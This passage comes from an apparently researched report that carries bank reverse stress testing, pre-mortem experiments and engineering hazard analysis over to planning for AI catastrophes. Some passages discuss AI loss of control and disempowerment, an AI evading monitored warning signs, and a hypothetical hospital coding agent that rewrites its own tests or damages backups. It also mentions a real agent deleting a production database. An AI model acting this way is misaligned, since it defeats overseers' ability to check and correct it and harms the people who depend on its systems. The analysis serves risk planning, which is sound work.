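The European Central Bank (ECB) tried the method on a larger scale. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) covers 110 banks, each of which had to invent a geopolitical crisis that would cut its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio by at least three percentage points. The ratio is the bank's CET1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, divided by its assets, weighted by risk.

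A bank that started with a ratio of 15% would still have 12% after losing three percentage points, which is far from insolvency. The ECB based this target on past losses and set it somewhat above the median. In European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points. About a fifth of the banks in the test chose a loss larger than the target.

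The banks weren't allowed to assume government support beyond what had already been approved. The ECB also asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which may not be the most likely. Common triggers were military conflicts, disrupted supply chains, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Most of the damage came through bad loans or lower interest income. In a few cases, a bank's simulation had no clear connection to the parts of its business most exposed to geopolitics.

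Some banks needed far more extreme events than others to lose the same amount of capital. The ECB says this may be because the bank is safe or because its model is bad at turning shocks into losses. The severity of the events alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a reverse stress test can make the banks with the worst models look safest.

Liquidity was a weak point too. Several banks assumed a large loss of capital but projected hardly any strain on their cash, though the two have tended to occur together in past crises. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares easily sold assets with the cash a bank might lose in a month of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, still above the legal minimum of 100%.

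The most useful finding was that many banks' rescue plans relied on the same actions. About 59% of the banks planned to cut dividends or other payouts, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 40% to sell loans or other assets. Each plan looked reasonable for one bank acting alone, but in a system-wide crisis banks would be selling similar assets at the same time, probably to few buyers and at low prices. The ECB could see this because it had all the plans, while each bank had only its own.

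Neither exercise shows whether reverse stress testing prevents failures, because neither central bank set up a comparison between banks that took the test and similar banks that didn't. Banks in New Zealand did report significant benefits, and the ECB found faults that it can now ask banks to fix.

### Generating thousands of scenarios

In both exercises, people at the banks had to think of the scenarios. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) uses a computer model to generate them instead. The model links 19 euro area economies with about 90 banks, which make up around 70% of the area's banking sector. It draws shocks from their historical distribution and calculates how each combination would affect growth, prices, interest rates and every bank's capital. In the model, if banks lend less because they are short of capital, the economy shrinks and the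 banks lose more capital.

Once the model has produced thousands of futures, the researchers run the reverse stress test by sorting them. They can fix a probability and look at, say, the worst 10% of outcomes, or fix a threshold and count how often the banking system crosses it. The system's CET1 ratio was 15.2% at the end of 2022. They find a 0.2% chance that it will be below 10% after one year, 2.8% after three years and 9% after five.

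The kind of disaster also changes with the horizon. Over one year, the worst cases combine weak growth with a surge in inflation, higher interest rates and falling asset prices. Over three years they look like an ordinary recession, and over five like a recession that doesn't end. In the worst 1% of five-year futures, the banking system's capital ratio is −3.2% or lower, meaning the banks' combined capital is gone. The model excludes bailouts and new money from investors, so its long-run figures are pessimistic.

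The definition of failure also affects which scenarios a search produces. *Enhancing Financial Stability* (2024), by the same three researchers, compares a search for scenarios with low bank capital to a search for scenarios with both low capital and weak lending. Both produce recessions, but falling asset prices matter more in the first and real interest rates matter more in the second. A planner who chooses a slightly different end state may therefore watch for different warning signs.

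Drawing many random scenarios is a very good way to find combinations of shocks that a committee would overlook, but it can't measure the residual category, because the model only recombines the kinds of shock that Europe has already had. A million draws would be no more likely than a thousand to include a shock with no precedent. Aikman and colleagues write that drawing many scenarios ensures that none are missed, but this is true only of scenarios the model can generate.

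### What failed banks had in common

All of these methods rest on the assumption that a bank's financial condition helps predict whether it will fail. Correia and colleagues tested this on accounts from 1863 to 2024 for about 37,000 American banks, of which more than 5,000 failed. The data have a gap between 1941 and 1959 but cover periods with and without federal deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to run, so modern data alone could make runs look less important than they are.

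Failing banks often grew quickly, then accumulated bad loans and lost capital over several years. As they weakened, they relied more on expensive funding from lenders who were sensitive to risk. Among banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and funding, more than a quarter failed within three years, a rate 10 to 25 times that of the average bank.

The team also measured how well simple models could pick out banks that would fail within a year. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing bank than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 50%. The models scored 86% on data from before deposit insurance and between 90% and 95% on data from the modern period. They did nearly as well on years the team had held back to test them.

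Even a good score leaves plenty of false alarms, because failures are rare. If 25 of a country's 5,000 banks will fail next year, a warning system that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy banks would identify 20 of the 25. It would also flag about 500 banks that survive. This still helps a supervisor, who can inspect about 520 banks more easily than 5,000, but it doesn't justify closing all the flagged banks.

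Runs were common before deposit insurance, when deposits fell by an average of 13% immediately before a bank failed, compared with 2% in the modern period. But failures with runs were just as predictable as failures without them, which is hard to explain if runs strike healthy banks at random.

Asset sales after the failures support the same conclusion. Before deposit insurance, a failed bank's assets sold for an average of only 52% of their book value. If the invented bank's assets had sold for 52, it would have been 40 short of its debts of 92. Even if closing the bank had destroyed a fifth of the assets' value, they would have been worth only 65 beforehand.

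Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks account for less than 8% of these early failures if closure destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth. They consider both assumptions extreme. The share would be higher if closure destroyed more than a fifth.

Most of these banks, then, failed because of their losses, and a run determined the timing. This supports using insolvency as the end state. The evidence is weaker for crises in which many banks fail together, because the combined predictions for individual banks explain about 40% of the variation in the overall failure rate. The team regards this as a large share, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

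### Stress tests that missed the failure

A stress test can miss a predictable failure if it uses the wrong shock. The US government regularly tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Both were still passing in early 2008, and that September the government had to take them over. The test defined failure clearly, but its assumptions about house prices were much milder than the crash that followed, and the regulator had left its model of mortgage defaults unchanged for years while lending standards fell.

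In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed after customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. The main scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test was a deep recession with short-term rates near zero, which would have made those bonds more valuable. SVB wasn't due to take the test until 2024, because the rules gave growing banks time to prepare.

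Anyone who read the notes to SVB's accounts could see the bank's condition. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its whole capital. The headline capital ratio excluded these losses. Insolvency was a good end state to watch for, but supervisors were slow to act on what the accounts showed, and the standard scenario had interest rates moving in the wrong direction.

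A European supervisor could make a similar mistake. Aikman and colleagues note that the EU's main stress test uses a single adverse scenario, and that officials often make it milder while making it comparable across countries. The paper's one-year worst cases, with high inflation and falling bond prices, resemble what hurt SVB, but the paper was published a year after the bank failed, so it didn't predict the failure.

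### How well the comparison works for AI

None of this banking research discusses AI, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. The research depends on bank supervisors having an agreed measure of how close a bank is to failure, records of thousands of past failures, the power to intervene, and a way to recover afterwards.

**Distance to failure.** Capital can measure how close a bank is to failure because every loss is counted in dollars. A flood and a fraud both reduce the same $8 billion. We have no common unit for adding an AI model's skill at hacking to a hospital's dependence on AI agents, or for subtracting either from society's ability to cope. Developers' capability thresholds measure how dangerous a model has become, but not how much damage everyone else could absorb.

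Particular services have a partial substitute for the bank's capital. Suppose a hospital can work on paper for five days and needs three to restore its computers, which leaves a margin of two days. Its managers could run a reverse stress test by asking what would make an outage last longer than five days, such as an AI agent that had also damaged the backups. Nobody can calculate such a margin for human control over AI in general.

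The warning signs for banks come from more than 5,000 failures, and many of them held up across 160 years of changing rules. There are no past cases of permanent disempowerment or extinction, and a short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going ten years without one, so even ten quiet years would only begin to rule out an annual risk that high.

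Bank supervisors know which troubled banks later failed and which recovered. Small AI incidents, such as the coding agent that deleted a production database, can help, but we have no AI catastrophe to compare them with, so we can't tell which were early signs of something worse. For the later stages of a pathway, blackouts and hospital shutdowns with ordinary causes may be better evidence, because patients need care whatever has brought the network down.

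An AI system might also work against the planner, as *Dark Speculation* warned, whereas borrowers don't default in order to undermine a stress test. A warning sign that has been reliable for years could fail once an attacker, human or AI, knows that someone is monitoring it.

**Power to intervene.** The ECB could require 110 banks to take its test, and serious weaknesses may affect how much capital it requires them to hold. Supervisors can also close a bank while it still has cash. But Correia and colleagues conclude that supervisors and depositors seem slow to react to bad news, which is one reason failures are so predictable.

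No authority has comparable powers over every AI developer, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. The regulators of hospitals, power grids and banks are a partial substitute, since they already have powers over organisations that use AI. They could require each organisation to work backwards from a long outage and submit its recovery plan. If half the hospitals in a country planned to call the same contractor, the regulator would notice, just as the ECB noticed that many banks planned to cut or sell the same things. Requiring these plans wouldn't give regulators control over how developers train their models.

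A banking system can recover when one bank fails. Other banks stay open, deposit insurance protects most customers, and supervisors can study what went wrong and change the rules. After what Stix and colleagues call Bounded loss of control, people could still learn from the failure and recover, though with heavy losses. They could not do so after extinction or permanent disempowerment.

For these outcomes, it makes more sense to start the exercise earlier. The central banks did this themselves. New Zealand's test stopped at the legal minimum and the ECB's stopped well above insolvency, while the banks could still act. An AI exercise could begin with a grid operator that can no longer revoke an agent's permissions but can still cut the power to its servers. Participants would then work out how this could have happened and how long the operator would still be able to cut the power. It is hard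 to know how early to start. The ECB could set its starting point from how much capital banks lost in earlier crises, but anyone designing the AI exercise would have to guess how far the grid operator was from the point of no return.

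## Experiments on pre-mortems and on imagining failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure, but people still have to think of the causes. Participants in an AI exercise would not have a bank's models to check their stories against, so they would depend heavily on what they can imagine and on whether they notice what they have left out. Psychologists have tested both abilities.

### Do people notice what a list omits?

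*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on omissions. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism or mischief, and a seventh covered "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

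Some people saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of its main branches. With the shorter tree, every case from a missing branch belongs under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should rise by the same amount. It rose by much less:

| Participants | Missing branches | "All other problems" in the full tree | Expected in the short tree | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
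| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The students in the second row had a tree with no battery branch, although students with the full tree thought the battery was the most common cause. Those with the full tree gave the three missing branches a total of 53 percentage points. In the second row, only about 15 of these points went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the remaining named branches. For example, the estimate for ignition rose from 14% to 34%.

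The mechanics did better, but they still moved only about 16 of the 38 missing points. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found the same pattern when comparing experts with laypeople. People who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened list, but they didn't fully correct for it.

The expected figures come from the people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was right about cars.

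Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this error. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Each of these could affect someone reading a list of AI catastrophes. The third isn't always a mistake, since a developer that tracks three dangerous capabilities has probably considered others and rejected them. But a reader can't tell a rejected danger from one that nobody considered. The mechanics also had years of experience with broken cars, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. If a planner simply asks colleagues to estimate the probability of the residual category, their estimate will probably be too low.

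### Splitting one danger into several

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judge a branch more important when the tree shows it as two pieces. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so the same event can seem more likely when it is described in more detail. Students in one of their experiments put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their average estimates added up to 73%.

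Psychologists call this unpacking. Whether it raises the estimate depends on the examples. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples could make it seem less likely, presumably because people then think about the unusual cases and forget the common ones. A list that illustrates "loss of control" only with exotic stories could make it seem less likely to readers.

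Other experiments have found that people lean towards giving every entry on a list the same probability. They seem to start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

Whoever draws up the list therefore influences the estimates. If a survey divides AI misuse into five kinds and leaves loss of control as one entry, misuse will probably receive a larger total. The organisers could test for this by giving half the respondents a list that divides loss of control instead.

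### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem to help teams find weaknesses in a plan before they carry it out. A critic usually asks what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, tells the team that the project has already failed and asks what did go wrong. Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises the procedure:

1. The team hears the plan.
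2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness or for political reasons.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

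This procedure could help in two ways. Assuming the failure may change how people search for causes, and the announcement gives everyone permission to criticise. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners, and a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the team already knew about the problem and the solution, and the pre-mortem got them to speak.

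In some versions, participants describe the failure before looking for its causes. MITRE's *Premortem* (2018), a guide from an American non-profit that does research for the government, asks participants to imagine that it is two years later and their project has utterly failed. They describe the outcome, leaving out behaviour and causes, and then list what could have caused it. An AI team could do the same with an end state and its pathways. It might describe a country whose officials can no longer overrule the AI systems that run its ports, and then ask how this came about.

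### What the 30% figure measures

In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, as Collins explains. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were. Guides to pre-mortems often present this figure as a 30% improvement in people's foresight from using the method.

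Klein described the result as a 30% increase in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But the 30% is an increase in the number of reasons people listed, which doesn't show that the reasons were correct. A group that lists thirteen reasons has 30% more than a group that lists ten, but all three extra reasons could be wrong.

Later descriptions of the experiment were even less accurate. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* says that the method made people 30% more accurate at identifying future outcomes, though the experiment had counted the reasons people came up with for an outcome they were given. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* presents the figure as a 30% chance of predicting outcomes correctly, which would mean being wrong 70% of the time.

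If a team wants more candidate pathways to a catastrophe, the original finding is still some reason to imagine that the catastrophe has already happened. The team would then have to find out which pathways are realistic, and the experiment doesn't help with that.

### Confidence, reasons and results

Later trials compared the full pre-mortem with other ways of reviewing a plan. Their results depend on whether they measured confidence, the number or quality of reasons, or what people did afterwards.

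The best-supported effect of a pre-mortem is that it makes people less confident in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

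Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence in a plan for responding to a possible security breach at a university. In their first experiment, with 53 students, people who imagined failure lost more confidence than people who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between working alone and in groups, but it was too small to rule one out.

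Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has a 60% chance of working, a drop of 20 points corrects a team's estimate of 80% but makes an estimate of 50% worse. Neither trial measured how likely the plan was to work, so we can't tell whether the students' judgements became more accurate.

Related methods have a mixed record. In 2004 Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam when they listed reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not replicate the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. *Backward planning* describes four experiments in which people planned a task by working back from the goal, rather than from a failure. In all four, they predicted longer completion times than people who planned forwards, and in the fourth their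 predictions were also less biased.

In the 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had happened gave more reasons for it than people who considered only that it might happen. The pre-mortem has a smaller advantage over asking for the worst case, which a planner could also do. In one comparison of these two methods, 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, and both methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In another, 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The methods produced different kinds of reasons in both comparisons, so a team with enough time could use both.

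**Quality of reasons.** The trial most relevant to a list of catastrophes measured whether people found a risk that others had missed. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming.

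Senior academics then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as high quality. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans", serious problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same technique, uses the term for risks that are unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic.

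Using a historical case makes this stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the teams had to find something that really happened. But 101 people in teams of four to six make only 17 to 25 teams, or around ten for each method. Some of the engineers may also have known about the US Navy's notorious trouble with torpedo fuses in the Second World War, although random assignment should have spread them across both methods. A torpedo can also fail in ways that engineers already understand, so the result may not carry over to a technology whose failures nobody has seen.

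Very few trials looked at what happened after people imagined a failure. In one, 52 army cadets worked in teams on short field exercises. They committed fewer fouls and fixated less with a pre-mortem than with a standard military method, and planning took no longer. The cadets could see within minutes whether a plan had worked, whereas an AI developer may wait years for a comparable test.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a larger set of studies: three preregistered and one pilot, with 2,345 people in total. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to their methods before collecting data.) Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led them to blame more of the failure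 on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results.

The subjects were individuals thinking about their own results, so a team reviewing a shared plan might behave differently. But an AI developer's staff would be similarly tempted to blame an imagined catastrophe on a reckless competitor or a foreign government, neither of which they control, before considering their own decision to release a model. The organiser of a pre-mortem could ask every participant to name at least one cause that their own team could have prevented.

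Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG's *The Use of Premortem Techniques in Risk Identification* (2017), from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, concludes from almost eight years of use that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques. The contractors know how long a session takes and how many risks it produces. But they didn't run a controlled trial, so better leaders or easier projects could explain part of the difference.

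### Detailed stories can seem too likely

A pre-mortem works by making a failure easy to imagine, which can distort estimates of how likely the failure is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did.

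Adding detail can even lead people to give impossible probabilities. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension, with or without an invasion. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

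Emotion may contribute as well. In *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, volunteers wrote down three bad consequences of each of several risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems, while a control group did arithmetic. The paper links mental images to perceived risk through negative feelings and stress. MITRE deliberately encourages such images in its guide by asking for "vivid detail" and extreme language. That may help people find causes, but it prepares them poorly for estimating a probability.

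Whether this distortion does harm depends partly on what people believed beforehand. In experiments reported in 1993, Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, found that working through plausible scenarios could widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. This can help, because people usually make these ranges too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that one bias offsets another, because detail makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely and so counters people's excessive confidence in the future they already expect.

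The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasts, that considering detailed scenarios can make experts' forecasts worse. He asked experts to consider such scenarios for the futures of countries including Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to futures of which only one could happen added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters. The scenarios also led them to give too much probability to dramatic changes that did not happen.

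These findings are compatible. Vividly imagining another future may help someone who has considered only one, but it may lead someone who already takes many futures seriously to overestimate how likely they all are. People who list AI catastrophes professionally are probably closer to the second group.

A planner can partly correct for this by making the probabilities of separate outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose a team has written detailed stories about an AI takeover, a war and an engineered pandemic, defined so that they can't overlap. It gives them 30%, 30% and 25%, and gives "anything else" 40%, for a total of 125%. Dividing every figure by 1.25 produces 24%, 24%, 20% and 32%. But if the stories inflated only the first three figures, "anything else" should not have dropped from 40% to 32%. The fault-tree experiments suggest that even 40% was probably too low.

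*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write the stories and another estimate their probabilities. This should help, because writers can become attached to their own stories. But the second team still has to read the stories, and the forecasters in 1982 overrated a story someone else had written. It would be safer to collect a first set of estimates based on short, plain descriptions, then ask people to justify any changes they make after reading the full stories.

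Asking people to explain an alternative outcome also tends to reduce the distortion. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on language models' forecasts, uses a similarly balanced pre-mortem prompt. The model has to imagine that the consensus forecast was far too high, and then that it was too low. A team could similarly explain why an AI catastrophe happened, and then why the same warning signs were not followed by one.

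### Barak's list and the "hot mess"

Barak's essay of July 2026 on Windows on Theory is in effect a pre-mortem carried out by one person. He asks readers to imagine that within the next decade or so the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He then describes five families of scenario that could explain it:

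- **Catastrophic misuse:** people use AI to cause a national or global catastrophe, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Misalignment and loss of control:** AI systems disempower people or harm them on a massive scale.
- **Concentration of power:** a few people take control of a democratic country, either through extreme inequality or by using AI to make the government authoritarian.
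- **A geopolitical shift:** AI changes the balance of power so that authoritarian countries can dominate democracies.
- **A "hot mess":** the catch-all for bad outcomes with no single cause.

Barak says the families can overlap, so nobody should add up their probabilities. He lists several because the measures against them can conflict, and he most emphasises the conflict between control and distribution. Control means restricting the strongest models, open models and information about research, which makes misuse harder. Distribution means giving many people access to AI and making its use by governments and laboratories more transparent, which makes it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else.

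He thinks neither extreme would work well and that the right balance depends on the threat. For cybersecurity, he expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, so he considers getting it to defenders at least as important as blocking attackers. He is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons, where he sees limiting what models will answer as a way to gain time for other defences, such as screening DNA orders and detecting viruses early.

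Barak works at OpenAI and Harvard, although he says the essay represents neither. OpenAI benefits from wide access to its models, which is a reason to check his arguments for distribution carefully. But the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing a power grab doesn't depend on his preferences. A planner who thinks misuse is much more likely could accept his analysis and still choose tighter control.

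If the transition does go badly, Barak guesses that it will be through a hot mess. His comparison is the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. He also gives an example of how it could happen with AI:

1. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and public opinion turns against it.
2. Data centre construction slows, and computing power becomes scarce.
3. Companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality.
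4. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
5. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so the best ones are available only for national security and for AI research inside the laboratories.
6. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret push of its own.
7. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead.
8. It is tempted to strike first.

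This story is unlikely even if every step is plausible. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 6%. The detail could easily make it seem more likely. But a hot mess of some kind can still be probable, because very many other sequences would also count as one.

A short list would probably lead people to underestimate the probability of a hot mess, for the reasons the fault-tree experiments suggest. If someone divided the probability equally among Barak's five families, the hot mess would get 20%. Listing the two kinds of misuse and the two kinds of concentrated power separately would make seven entries and reduce that share to 14%. Barak's own estimate goes against this tendency, so the form of his list is less likely to have misled him, but the estimate is still a guess with no calculation behind it.

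Barak describes the hot mess as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which create different problems for a planner. "None of the above" is an ordinary catch-all category. "All of the above" covers dangers already on the list that combine in milder forms. He mentions six destabilising trends, including inequality, disinformation, rising tension between countries and AI accidents that undermine public confidence.

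Suppose there are six such trends, each with a 2% chance of becoming catastrophic by itself. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. Suppose each also has a 30% chance of becoming serious but not catastrophic, and that any three serious trends together would cause a disaster. The chance of at least three is about 26%. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on assuming that three are enough, but they show how the combination could be more dangerous than all the single catastrophes, even if the list is complete. A planner who set an alarm for each trend only at the catastrophic level would get no warning of such a combination.

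The hot mess is also less of a problem for a list of end states than for a list of causes. Barak's example has eight steps and no single cause, but a first strike could lead to large-scale war, which a planner can name and prepare for. A hot mess that slowly weakened institutions and reduced people's influence would be as hard to plan for as any other gradual disempowerment.

The example also gives planners a reason to test their safeguards together. In step five, the government restricts AI to prevent another terrorist attack, which adds to the secrecy and fear that make a war more likely. Someone reviewing only the entry for misuse might record the restriction as a success. Other measures against misuse conflict much less with preventing war. For example, Barak recommends better monitoring of DNA synthesis, which would make a biological attack harder without requiring a government to reserve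 the best models for itself.

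## Comparisons of engineering methods for finding hazards

A pre-mortem finds only the hazards its participants happen to think of. Safety engineers try to rely less on inspiration by following a procedure in which they answer set questions about each part of a system. If such a procedure worked perfectly, two competent teams examining the same system would produce nearly the same list of hazards. A few studies have checked whether they do.

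### Four methods applied to one coding agent

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI coding agent change the live software that doctors use to prescribe medicines. The agent writes a change, automated tests check it, and a deployment tool puts it into use. A monitoring program alerts an engineer to anything odd, and the engineer can stop the agent and restore the previous version.

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The team asks how the agent, the tests, the deployment tool and the monitor could each fail, and what would happen next. For example, the tests might not cover dose calculations, so a change that doubles a dose could pass them and reach patients. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

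*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) objects to multiplying the scores because they are only rankings, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. A confusing label with scores of 3, 8 and 8 and a corrupted prescription with scores of 8, 3 and 8 both come to 192, though few hospitals would consider them equally urgent.

A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, starts from what the system is supposed to do and applies guide words to it. Here the intention might be "the agent sends a tested change to the live system":

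- **No:** an urgent security fix never arrives.
- **More:** the agent also changes files that nobody asked it to touch.
- **Less:** only half of a change goes live, and two parts of the software now use different units.
- **Early:** the change goes live before the tests have finished.
- **Late:** the correction to a wrong dose arrives after nurses have given the evening medicines.

For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes and consequences.

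*Fault tree analysis* starts from a failure and works back to its causes. For the hospital, the failure might be that doctors can't prescribe for a whole day, which would require the live system to go down and staff to be unable to restore it. If the system has a 2% chance of going down each year and restoring it fails 5% of the time, the annual chance of the failure is 0.1%. But this assumes that the two problems are independent. If the agent can write to the backups as well as the live system, one mistake could destroy both, and the true figure could be as high as 2%.

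*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, looks at how the parts control one another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The team names the losses it won't accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. (In STPA a "hazard" is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions, which is narrower than a potential source of harm.)
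2. It draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. It takes each command in the diagram and asks whether it could be unsafe because it is missing, because giving it does harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. It works out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

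The engineer might never send the command to stop the agent, or might send it while the agent is halfway through converting a database, which would leave some prescriptions unreadable. The engineer might also lift the command before anyone has found the fault.

Timing may be the hardest problem. If the agent makes a change every two minutes and an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the engineer, 15 more changes will be live by then. The agent, the monitor and the engineer may all have done what the designers intended, so a team looking for broken parts could easily miss the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that a loss can occur while every component works properly. It predicts that errors of timing and duration will be especially hard to overcome when AI acts faster than the people controlling it.

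### Which methods need an end state to start from

| Method | Starting point | Does someone have to supply the end state? |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part or step | No |
| HAZOP | Each thing the system should do | No |
| Fault tree analysis | One failure | Yes |
| STPA | Unacceptable losses | Yes |

FMEA and HAZOP can lead a team to an outcome nobody had in mind at the start. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to the agent's edits might realise that the agent could rewrite its own tests, and that after a few months nobody would know whether the software was safe. But a team follows consequences only as far as it thinks its job extends. The hospital's engineers would probably stop at a wrong prescription and not ask what would happen if every hospital in the country used the same agent.

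Fault trees and STPA are better suited to finding pathways to an end state that someone has already named than to listing end states. Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent inside an AI company, starting from a stated list of losses and assuming that an existing threat model had supplied the 18 hazards. The analysis produced new explanations of how things could go wrong, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown.

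*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from other industries and advises AI companies to combine several, including some that work forwards and some that work backwards. Other fields often don't combine methods. Of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two. Most used FMEA.

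### Two teams in one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods in a London service for patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots. One team used HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA. The other used the structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, which relies on guide words and prompts as HAZOP does but takes less time. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

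Two of the researchers then compared the lists:

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one team sometimes split a risk that the other listed as one.)

More than half of the risks on each team's list were missing from the other's. The teams agreed closely about the blood test, where each found five risks and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT team found five risks and the HFMEA team found 13, and none fully matched.

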